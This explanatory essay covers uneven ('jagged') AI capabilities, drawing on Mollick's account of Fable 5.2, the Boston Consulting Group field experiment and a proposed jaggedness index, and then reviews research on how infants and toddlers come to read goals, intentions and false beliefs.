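# Uneven AI capabilities and how far to trust AI judgment in social situations

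## What does it mean to say that an AI's abilities are uneven?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can outperform human experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. People judge a new colleague's abilities from a few pieces of work, which is mostly reliable because people who are good at one task tend to be good at certain others. An AI system's abilities don't go together in the same way, so its success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at the next. The same problem arises with social judgments, which depend on understanding what other people want, know, believe and intend.

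In an example from *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026), Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 did scholarship at an expert's level but twice misjudged what an adult reader would enjoy. Mollick asked it to recreate, in a fun and engaging way, a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model read Auden's published scholarship, used it to annotate the poems, and built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on the syllabus. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the work would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful instead, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells.

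### Basic terms

A system like Fable is built on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of a sentence about a professor and a student that breaks off after "gave the student a lower grade than he". The model should give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that really came next more probable. Further training, much of it on people's choices between competing answers, turns the model into an assistant that holds a conversation and follows instructions. Even Mitchell's small example relies on a fact about people, that students have expectations about their grades, and text is full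 of such facts. How much understanding of people a model can get from them is disputed.

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to people and to use them to explain and predict behavior. A shop assistant uses it when she sees a customer check a coat's price tag twice and put the coat back, and then offers a cheaper one.

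Developers usually report what a model can do by its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. One overall score can hide large differences between abilities. A capability profile is more informative because it lists a system's performance on each ability. Deployers, the organizations that put AI systems to use, need this profile most. For example, a bank that lets a chatbot answer complaints has to decide whether the chatbot may also judge which customers are confused, angry or lying, and a high score in mathematics doesn't show whether it can do this well.

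### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), a field experiment with management consultants. The paper describes the limit of what AI can do as an irregular line. AI assistance improves people's work on tasks inside the line and makes it worse on tasks beyond it. Two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides, even within one assignment. When the working paper came out in September 2023, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional performance, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). *Organization Science* published the final version of the paper in March 2026.

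The researchers recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at that level, and split them between two sets of tasks. Everyone first did a comparable task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good instructions for it.

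In one set, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and did up to 18 tasks to prepare for its launch, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without it, and human graders rated the quality of their answers about 32 percent higher on average.

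The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes of interviews with company insiders, and the interviews held details that changed the answer. GPT-4, with all of this material and the instructions, tended to reach the wrong conclusion. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5 percent picked the right brand. The figure was 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who had also received the guidance on using it. (The gap between the two AI groups is statistically weak.)

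Consultants with AI also wrote more coherent recommendations. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated each one's coherence from 1 to 10, and the averages were 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with AI, and 7.3 with AI and guidance. Even among the wrong answers, those written with AI scored higher. A manager who judged the recommendations by their coherence would therefore have preferred the groups that were wrong more often.

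The experiment doesn't show how often AI fails in consulting, because the researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle without close human guidance, and adjusted it in trials until it did. They acknowledge that using a single such task is a limitation. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models may well solve this case. The more lasting finding is that many of the participants, who were highly selected professionals working on a familiar type of problem, did not notice that the task was beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably, and relied on it too much.

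### How to measure jaggedness

Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with a model. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team proposed a way to describe the model itself in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Raw scores on different tests, such as 13 points in a mathematics contest and 41 percent on a set of visual puzzles, aren't comparable because they are on different scales. The team therefore expresses each score by its distance from human performance on the same test. For task $i$, the z-score is the model's score $x_i$ minus the human average $\mu_i$, divided by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A z-score of 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group.

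Some models are so far above people at some tasks that one enormous z-score would swamp everything else. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each value at a limit $C$, for instance 3:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The list of clipped z-scores is the system's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ condenses it into one number, the standard deviation of those scores around their own mean $\bar{z}'$ over $N$ tasks:

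$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

Morris and colleagues give an example using two successive Google models and two tests. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids.

| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
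|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Math | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Math | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the difference between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of −1.02 and 1.99, so $J$ = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 0.47 and 2.29, so $J$ = 0.91. The average z-score also rose, from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model is both stronger and more even on these two tasks.

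These figures don't show that AI abilities are becoming more even. Morris and colleagues use them to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two benchmarks in particular. The AIME also has a maximum score of 15, which corresponds to a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99. Because the mathematics score had so little room to rise, any improvement of more than about 12 percentage points in visual reasoning was bound to lower $J$. A harder mathematics test might have shown the gap widening.

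The human baseline matters just as much. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as an expert one, while the visual baseline is a human average. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems, so against a sample of ordinary adults both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics. $J$ would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, even though the models' answers would be the same.

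Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of choosing the tasks to list. The list can be based on the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people (some ten to twenty headings, such as reasoning and memory), on practical skills such as coding or social-emotional skill, or on what people actually use AI for. The psychological list is compact, but a high score under one heading may be a poor guide to performance in real work. Lists of practical skills are easier for a buyer to interpret but can run to thousands of entries.

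The result also depends on how many tasks the list includes from each area. Suppose a system is two standard deviations above people at everything technical and one below them at reading a social situation. Although its weakness stays the same, $J$ is 1.5 for a profile with one technical and one social task, 0.9 with nine technical tasks and one social task, and 0 with no social tasks.

The index $J$ measures only the spread of a system's abilities, so $J$ = 0 doesn't mean that the system is good. A system that is one standard deviation worse than people at every task scores 0, as does one that is two standard deviations better at every task. A high value isn't always bad. Morris and colleagues note that a very jagged system may depend on people for the things it does poorly, which makes it less likely to carry out a complex plan on its own. But a system that excels at coding and has little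 sense of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. The profile is therefore more useful to a deployer than the index, which doesn't show which ability is weak.

### Where the gaps lie in late 2026

The kinds of weakness have changed quickly. In April 2025 Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI with the breadth of human ability). He described them as superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025).

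By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had become much better at the things they did best. Mollick wrote in *The Overhang* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks' worth of human work, given proper guidance. An AI system also solved the unit distance problem, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. The mathematician Steven Strogatz discusses this solution with Mitchell in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

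In November Mollick judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, on a definition that requires an AI to match most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. This definition excludes dealing with other people. Mollick still found gaps in the tasks it covers, but these were now in taste and judgment, which are harder to describe than the earlier simple errors and invented facts. Besides the joyless course and the bell-ringing game, the literary commentary was also flawed. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but "it did not notice any of these problems itself".

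This last observation matters most to a deployer. A flaw that takes minutes to fix is a minor problem when somebody competent checks the output. If nobody checks and the system doesn't detect the flaw, it reaches the customer.

The example is only one user's account of a few sessions before the model's public launch. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the post, found it a convincing demonstration of what the model can do but could not afford to try the same tasks. Mollick is also unsure whether the failures reflect a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the AI. The request did ask for fun, which makes an unclear request a less likely explanation, at least for the first version. The same model did well on a similar demand when Mollick asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. It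 wrote six games that were fun to play, without further help. So Fable 5.2 can sometimes judge what people enjoy. It did this well for a small gadget and badly for a poetry course, and a user could not have told from the requests which one would succeed.

### Are the failures predictable?

Mitchell's essay focuses on this unpredictability. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Mitchell argues that this isn't true of AI, and that systems that do extremely well can fail, often unexpectedly. One example is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at Apple added a remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total, and found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. In the Quanta interview, Mitchell adds that a model can write a coherent short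 story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about it.

Some of this evidence is dated. The kiwi experiment used models that are now well behind the best, and Mollick reports that simple mistakes are no longer what holds the newest ones back. But Mitchell's objection to benchmarks doesn't depend on any particular model. A system may have seen the test questions during training. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. One network trained to classify skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors tend to photograph malignant lesions with a ruler beside them. Tests made for people also rely on the assumption that the test-taker hasn't absorbed a large part of the internet.

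Mitchell's favorite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever he could not see the questioner's face, because people were unconsciously giving the answer away with tiny signals. Quanta Magazine's interview includes a modern counterpart, an AI system that could still answer questions about scientific diagrams after researchers removed the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions was enough. Hans's skill at reading faces was mistaken for arithmetic, whereas in a written test of theory of mind, an AI's skill with word patterns might be mistaken for an understanding of people.

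People are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with money, and students pass exams on material they have memorized but don't understand. Morris and colleagues account for this in their measure. Because no one is equally good at everything, they compare a model with a whole population. They count the model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble the human ones, so jaggedness in this sense depends on the people judging the model as well as on the model itself.

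That answers the complaint that AI is being held to a standard no human meets, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. People have a lifetime's experience of human unevenness. They expect a surgeon to need an accountant, but also to understand that a frightened patient wants reassurance. Their expectations of AI are less accurate, which is one reason Mitchell repeats the field's old saying that easy things are hard and hard things are easy (a version of Moravec's paradox).

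Still, Mitchell's contrast between people and machines is probably too sharp. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 language models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could produce on 155 scientific questions, and compared the results with a similar test on general questions. Across models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Skill at one task therefore predicted skill at a related one, though a good part of the variation remained unexplained. OpenAI's models improved on general questions but leveled off on scientific ones, while Anthropic's did relatively better on science.

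Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. This is weaker evidence of unevenness than it looks, because the count had no upper limit and a model that averages more ideas has more room to vary. The differences between subjects are stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, though the two fields share much of their subject matter, so the first result would have given a physicist little reason to expect the second. These models are older than the ones Mollick tested, and none of the questions concerned people.

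## When and how do children learn to read other people's intentions?

Measuring jaggedness in social judgment requires knowing the human pattern of abilities. Much of that knowledge comes from developmental psychologists, who study the order in which children come to understand people. The earliest of these abilities is intention reading, which means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Infants show signs of it in their first year. Most children can't tell an experimenter that a person will act on a mistaken belief until they are about four. Some psychologists have also claimed that infants and toddlers grasp beliefs and prefer kind characters. The evidence for those two claims is much weaker than the evidence that infants understand goals, and large recent studies have weakened it further.

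### How looking-time tests work

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure where they look and for how long. In a looking-time test, researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) describe the usual procedure in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*. The experimenter repeatedly shows an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. By then the infant has formed an expectation about events of this kind. The experimenter then shows two new events, one that fits the expectation and one that violates it. If infants look longer at the second, they have told the two apart, and the researchers can infer what they had expected.

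Looking time is indirect evidence of what a baby understands, since a baby may stare at something simply because it is new or complicated. A good experiment is therefore designed so that, if babies understand intentions, the result should be the opposite of what novelty or complexity would produce. It also varies the toys, sides and order from infant to infant so that ordinary preferences cancel out. Samples tend to be small because babies get fussy. In their first experiment, Daum and colleagues kept 24 infants and excluded 19 others, mostly for fussiness.

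### Goals in the first year

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review by Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), describes it. Infants of 6 and 9 months repeatedly watched a hand reach out and grasp one of two toys. Once the infants had lost interest, the toys changed places. The hand then either took a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy. Infants who had only memorized the movement should have found the new path more surprising. Instead, they looked longer when the hand took the old path to a different toy, as if they understood that the hand had been reaching for a particular toy rather than a place.

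Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Many laboratories have since replicated the basic effect.

Gergely Csibra, a psychologist who ran some of the next experiments, points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003) that infants could produce Woodward's result simply by connecting a hand with the toy it ends up holding. But to see an action as goal-directed, an observer has to understand that someone does it to bring something about and would do something else if circumstances changed. For example, a person pulls the cork from a bottle to get at the wine, so nobody expects them to do it when the bottle is empty.

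Csibra, György Gergely and their colleagues tested this in two studies (1995 and 1999) with cartoons of two balls. One ball repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach the other. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball jumped as before, and in the other it rolled straight across. Infants aged 9 and 12 months looked longer at the familiar jump, even though the straight path was new to them. In a control version, the obstacle had stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose, and the infants no longer looked longer at the jump. The balls had no faces or limbs, which is one reason researchers could later adapt such cartoons for machines, as in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark for AI systems.

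Infants can also work out a goal they never see anyone reach. Csibra describes a cartoon in which a large ball chases a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap, the large one has to go around, and both leave the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In another version the small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the large ball rolled past it instead of stopping beside it.

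Infants show a similar sensitivity to efficiency in what they copy. Most 14-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead later do the same. If the adult is using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority copy her. The rest apparently infer that she used her forehead because her hands were occupied, and use their own hands because they are free.

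Csibra proposes that infants link an action, the physical surroundings and an end state. If they know two of these, they can infer the third by assuming that the action is an efficient way to reach the end state in those surroundings. He calls this a "teleological stance", and it doesn't require any idea of others' thoughts or feelings. An infant could expect the ball to take the shortest route without attributing any desire or belief to it. So these experiments support the view that infants attribute goals early, but a further argument is needed to conclude that they have a theory of mind.

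Early goal reading also has limits. Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents who help others* that infants of 5 to 10 months can interpret a direct reach for an object, but that only older infants and toddlers understand that someone who opens a box containing a toy wants the toy. Infants also read goals slowly. Daum and colleagues showed 9-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a disk and came out to visit one of two toys. After the toys had changed places, the infants' looking times depended on which toy the fish visited. But while the fish was still hidden, they showed no sign of looking ahead to the toy it had visited before. If anything, they looked toward that toy's old location. In a second experiment with children of different ages, looking times and glances ahead agreed only after the third birthday.

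Infants may have had difficulty partly because they were watching a fish. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014) showed 15-month-olds a film of a real woman who grasped one of two toys. The toys then changed places, and the woman raised her hand and stopped halfway. On average, 75 percent of the infants' predictive glances went to the toy she had grasped before. In a second group, who had seen her touch the toy with the back of her hand, 55 percent did, which is no different from chance. Infants also took longer to make a prediction based on the woman's goal than one based on where she had reached before. A child of this age can therefore know someone's goal and still be slow to use that knowledge, which matters in real interactions.

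### What effort reveals

People want some things more than others, and the effort they make is a clue to how much. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants use this clue in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. They start from a simple model of a rational agent, who chooses the action with the highest utility $U$. Utility is the reward $R$ of reaching a goal state $S$ minus the cost $C$ of the action $A$ that leads there:

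$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

In their illustration, a character can approach a triangle worth 5 at a cost of 3, or a square worth 1 at a cost of 2. The utilities are 2 and −1, so the character will probably go to the triangle. An observer has the reverse problem. The observer sees the action and has to infer the rewards and costs behind it, which Liu and colleagues describe with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R,C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid C,R)\,P(R,C)$$

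The left side is the probability of a particular combination of rewards and costs, given the action. It rises with the probability that a rational agent with those rewards and costs would take that action, and with how plausible the combination was before the action.

In the first experiment a round character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target and refused to jump a medium one. For the other target it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. Suppose, to simplify, that the character jumps whenever the reward is at least as great as the cost. Then

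$$C_{\text{low}} \le R_1 < C_{\text{medium}} \le R_2 < C_{\text{high}}$$

and the second target must be worth more to it, although it has reached both equally often. In the test, both targets stood on level ground at the same distance. Infants who had made the inference should have been surprised when the character chose the first one.

Higher jumps are also longer and faster, so infants might have responded to those features instead of to effort. Two more experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different width. The results all went in the same direction:

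| Obstacle | Number of infants | Average looking time when the character chose the less valued target | Average looking time when it chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

These are differences between group averages, and individual infants varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 11 to 18 seconds. The results for ramps and gaps were only moderately strong on their own, but together the data from all 80 infants are fairly good evidence, especially as Liu and colleagues had fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance. Their model also accounted for all their findings and several earlier ones, while simpler models that used only effort, only rewards or particular visual cues did not. The experiments covered only physical effort, so it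 remains open whether infants also weigh risk or mental effort.

### From watching to joining in

In looking-time studies infants only watch, but *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) had them take part in an interaction. A woman handed them toys, but sometimes she was unwilling to give one up, and teased the child with it or played with it herself. Other times she was unable to hand it over, for example because she dropped it by accident. Although the child went without the toy either way, infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted with more impatience, such as reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

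An unwilling adult moves differently from a clumsy one, so infants might have reacted to the movements rather than the intentions behind them. The experimenters used various kinds of refusal, which makes that less likely. The change between 6 and 9 months also fits reasonably well with the cartoon experiments, which is encouraging because they used completely different methods.

By 18 months, children can act on what an adult meant to do, even when the adult's attempt failed. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave 40 children five unfamiliar objects, one at a time. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Ten children saw an adult pull it apart. Ten saw him try and fail because his hand slipped off the end, but he gave no hint in words or facial expression that anything had gone wrong. Another ten saw him handle the objects without making such an attempt,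 and the last ten saw no demonstration.

Children who had seen the adult only fail completed an average of 4.0 of the five intended acts, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the adult succeed. The two control groups averaged 1.0 and 1.2. The children who had seen only failures took about five seconds to produce each act, not significantly longer than those who had seen it done, so they did not discover the acts by fiddling with the objects.

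Nine of the ten children who had watched the adult handle the objects in arbitrary ways copied at least one of those movements, so 18-month-olds do imitate what they see. But when they see a failed attempt, they tend to do what the person meant to do.

Meltzoff then built a device with two pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off, as the hand had done. Of the 30 children who watched a person fail, 60 percent pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of the 30 who watched the machine. This suggests that children attribute aims to people and not to machines. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so a general reluctance to copy machines could explain part of the gap. Csibra adds that 12-month-olds fail the original task, perhaps because they must ignore the result they saw and imagine a different one. Meltzoff leaves open whether 18-month-olds think of intentions as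 mental states that cause behavior or are still developing that idea.

Children of the same age also use their understanding of intentions to help people. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months, using ten situations in which a man they had just met had a problem. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each child saw five of these problems and five control versions, in which the man had thrown the marker down on purpose or wanted to put the magazines on top of the cabinet.

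In six of the ten situations, the children performed the helpful act more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, without any reward. They gave 84 percent of their help within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or mentioned his problem. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched things that a familiar caretaker couldn't reach, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a stretched-out arm makes a goal unusually easy to read.

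Children start helping others at around 14 months, and then help more often and in more ways over the following months, according to Warneken (2009). That is at least five months after infants first pass tests of goal reading. Some of the delay may be due to limited motivation or motor skill. Still, a child who correctly expects what someone will do next can't necessarily act on that knowledge.

### Where goal reading comes from

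Psychologists disagree about how much of this ability infants have to learn. Supporters of core knowledge, among them Elizabeth Spelke, one of Liu's co-authors, think that infants start life with a few abstract systems for understanding the world, including one for agents who pursue goals efficiently. This would explain why infants find goals in the movements of balls and other shapes that look nothing like people. It also fits the fact that 10-month-olds understand how much effort jumps and climbs take before they can do either themselves. But Liu and colleagues accept that their experiments don't settle the question. A 10-month-old has had months to watch other people and has felt the effort of lifting an arm or keeping upright.

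A rival theory is that infants learn about other people's actions from their own. The best-known evidence comes from research with "sticky mittens", which Robson and Kuhlmeier describe. Three-month-olds can swing their arms at a toy but can't yet grasp it, so researchers gave some of them Velcro-covered mittens that toys stuck to. Afterward these infants expected an adult in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy, as older infants do in Woodward's experiment. Infants without the practice didn't expect this, and watching someone else use the mittens didn't help. Similarly, ten-month-olds who had practiced pulling a toy closer with a cane understood another person's use of the cane, while those who had only watched did not.

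The sticky-mittens result shows that practice can help, but not that infants need it. Robson and Kuhlmeier list several cases in which infants read the goals of actions they could never have performed, such as those of nonhuman agents and movements that no human body could make. More recently, Woo and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can work out what another person is reaching for before they have any experience of reaching themselves.

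Robson and Kuhlmeier discuss a compromise in which infants first identify a goal from general cues, such as how the agent moves, and then use their own motor system to predict how the agent will reach it. Motor experience would then make predictions faster and more precise, but it wouldn't be where infants get the idea that actions have goals. This account seems to fit the evidence so far best, though it doesn't rule out that infants learn the idea by watching people.

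### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some researchers went further and argued that infants judge what they see. In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill, while a second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. The infants preferred the helper to the hinderer when offered a choice afterward. The study suggested that people start to evaluate others morally before their first birthday. It became very influential, but attempts to repeat it had mixed results.

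ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, then tried to settle the matter. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and could include 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Among those who saw the original scene, 49.34 percent preferred the helper. The other infants saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, and 55.85 percent preferred the one that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other.

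A strong preference would have been hard to miss in a sample this large. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. Their experiment tested only the hill scene, so infants might still favor helpers in other settings. The result also doesn't weaken the evidence about infants' understanding of goals, because an infant could understand that the climber wants to reach the top without caring who helps it.

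### From desires to false beliefs

From about the age of two, children can talk about what people want and think, and researchers can ask them questions. Meltzoff notes that children say what they want before they say what they think, and that they understand that other people can have different desires before they understand that other people can have different beliefs.

In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu turned this sequence into a scale of five short tasks for preschool children. Each task uses a toy figure and a simple question, and the tasks get harder in this order:

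| What the child has to understand | Example of the task |
|---|---|
| People can want different things | The child likes cookies and the figure likes carrots. Which snack will the figure choose? |
| People can believe different things | The child guesses that a cat is in the bushes, and the figure thinks it is in the garage. Where will the figure look? |
| Someone who hasn't seen something may not know it | The child has looked into a drawer and the figure hasn't. Does the figure know what is inside? |
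| Someone can believe something false | The child has seen that a bandage box contains a toy pig. What will a figure who has never opened the box think is inside? |
| Someone can feel one thing and show another | A boy is sad about a joke but wants to hide it. How does he feel, and how will he try to look? |

Children who pass a later task have usually passed the earlier ones. If a child passes the hidden-emotion task, that is good evidence that the child also understands that people can want different things, so testers don't need to check every step separately.

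The fourth step has attracted the most research. A false-belief task tests whether someone expects a person with a mistaken belief to act on that belief rather than on the facts. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) describe the classic version in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*. A boy called Maxi sees an object put in one place, and someone moves it while he is away. The researcher then asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. Most 3-year-olds name the place where the object really is, while many 4-year-olds name the place where Maxi left it. Researchers have confirmed this change many times, placing it at various points between the ages of 3 and 5.

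Once children pass false-belief tasks, they pass them for many topics and in many formats. At about the same time, they begin to understand that a belief represents a thing in a particular way, so someone who sees one object under two appearances may wrongly believe there are two objects. Testing for this understanding has become the main way to find out whether younger children understand beliefs at all.

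### Do toddlers already track beliefs?

From 2005 onward, several experiments without spoken questions seemed to show that children understand false beliefs long before they can pass the Maxi task. Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026) review them in *False belief attribution in toddlers*. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for an object somewhere other than where she believed it was. Two-year-olds looked in anticipation toward the place where someone wrongly believed a toy was. Eighteen-month-olds who saw an adult struggle with a box took into account what the adult thought was in it when they chose how to help. Low and colleagues add that 3-year-olds who give the wrong answer aloud often look toward the right place.

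Defenders of early mental-state understanding take these results at face value and argue that children have a single system for reasoning about minds from very early on, perhaps from birth. They say the Maxi task hides this ability because a child also has to understand the question, choose between two answers and hold back the one that fits the child's own knowledge. Low and colleagues object that if self-control were the main obstacle, children in cultures with better self-control should do better on standard false-belief tasks, but they don't show a matching advantage.

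Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed instead that people have two systems. One is fast, largely automatic, and present in infants as well as adults. The other is slower and more flexible, develops later with the help of language and self-control, and represents beliefs as adults understand them. The fast system keeps a simpler record of where a person last encountered an object, and uses it to predict that the person will act as if the object were still there. This is enough to predict correctly what Maxi will do, without any concept of belief.

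The two views make different predictions when someone is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is, because a record of locations can't capture such a mistake. In one experiment that Low and colleagues describe, a robot was red on one side and blue on the other, and an onlooker who never saw both sides should have believed there were two robots. Four-year-olds and most adults correctly said what the onlooker would do, but they looked in the wrong place, though they had looked in the right place in simpler tasks about location. A single system for reasoning about minds doesn't easily explain why adults would look in the wrong place while giving the right answer.

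Toddlers show a similar limit when they help others. In one experiment, toddlers watched an adult see a toy rabbit go into a box. Someone then turned the rabbit into a toy carrot, either in front of the adult or while she was away, and moved it to another box in front of her. When she struggled to open the first box, most toddlers opened it for her whether or not she had seen the change. When the task depended only on the toy's location, toddlers did distinguish between an adult who knew it had been moved and one who didn't.

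One of the other side's counterexamples is a study in which 17-month-olds seemed to understand that a thief who replaced a rattling toy with a silent lookalike meant to fool its owner. Low and colleagues find this interpretation implausible, partly because the thief could much more easily have taken a rattling toy from a closed box, and the trick would fail as soon as the owner shook the toy. They also point out that the test conditions differed in ways unrelated to the thief's intentions.

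Grazzani and colleagues carried out a stricter test, which Butterfill and Apperly had proposed in 2013. They first let 50 toddlers aged 20 to 24 months play with a puppet that had a wolf on one side and a granny on the other. Each child then watched one of two videos. In both, an actress sees the wolf at one side of a screen, later sees the granny leave at the other side, and reaches behind the screen for the wolf. In the false-belief video, the puppet turns around while she is out of the room, so her search makes sense. In the true-belief video, she has watched it turn and should know that the wolf has left too. Toddlers who understand her beliefs should find her search in the true-belief video surprising.

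The toddlers showed no sign of surprise. They looked for slightly less time at the area around the actress's searching hand in the true-belief video (1.9 seconds, against 2.6 in the other), though this difference could easily be chance. The result fits the two-systems account, but it is weak evidence. With only 25 children per video, the study had about a 40% chance of detecting a real medium-sized difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, and Grazzani and colleagues used a stricter standard. They urge "extreme caution", and the null result may only mean that the toddlers couldn't follow the story in a complicated one-minute video.

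A much larger ManyBabies study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), tested something easier than false belief, which was whether people's glances ahead differ when a character knows something and when it doesn't. The glances of 703 adults clearly differed, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character's goal would take it. As in the rest of the infant research, the evidence that young children understand goals is better than the evidence that they understand what people know.

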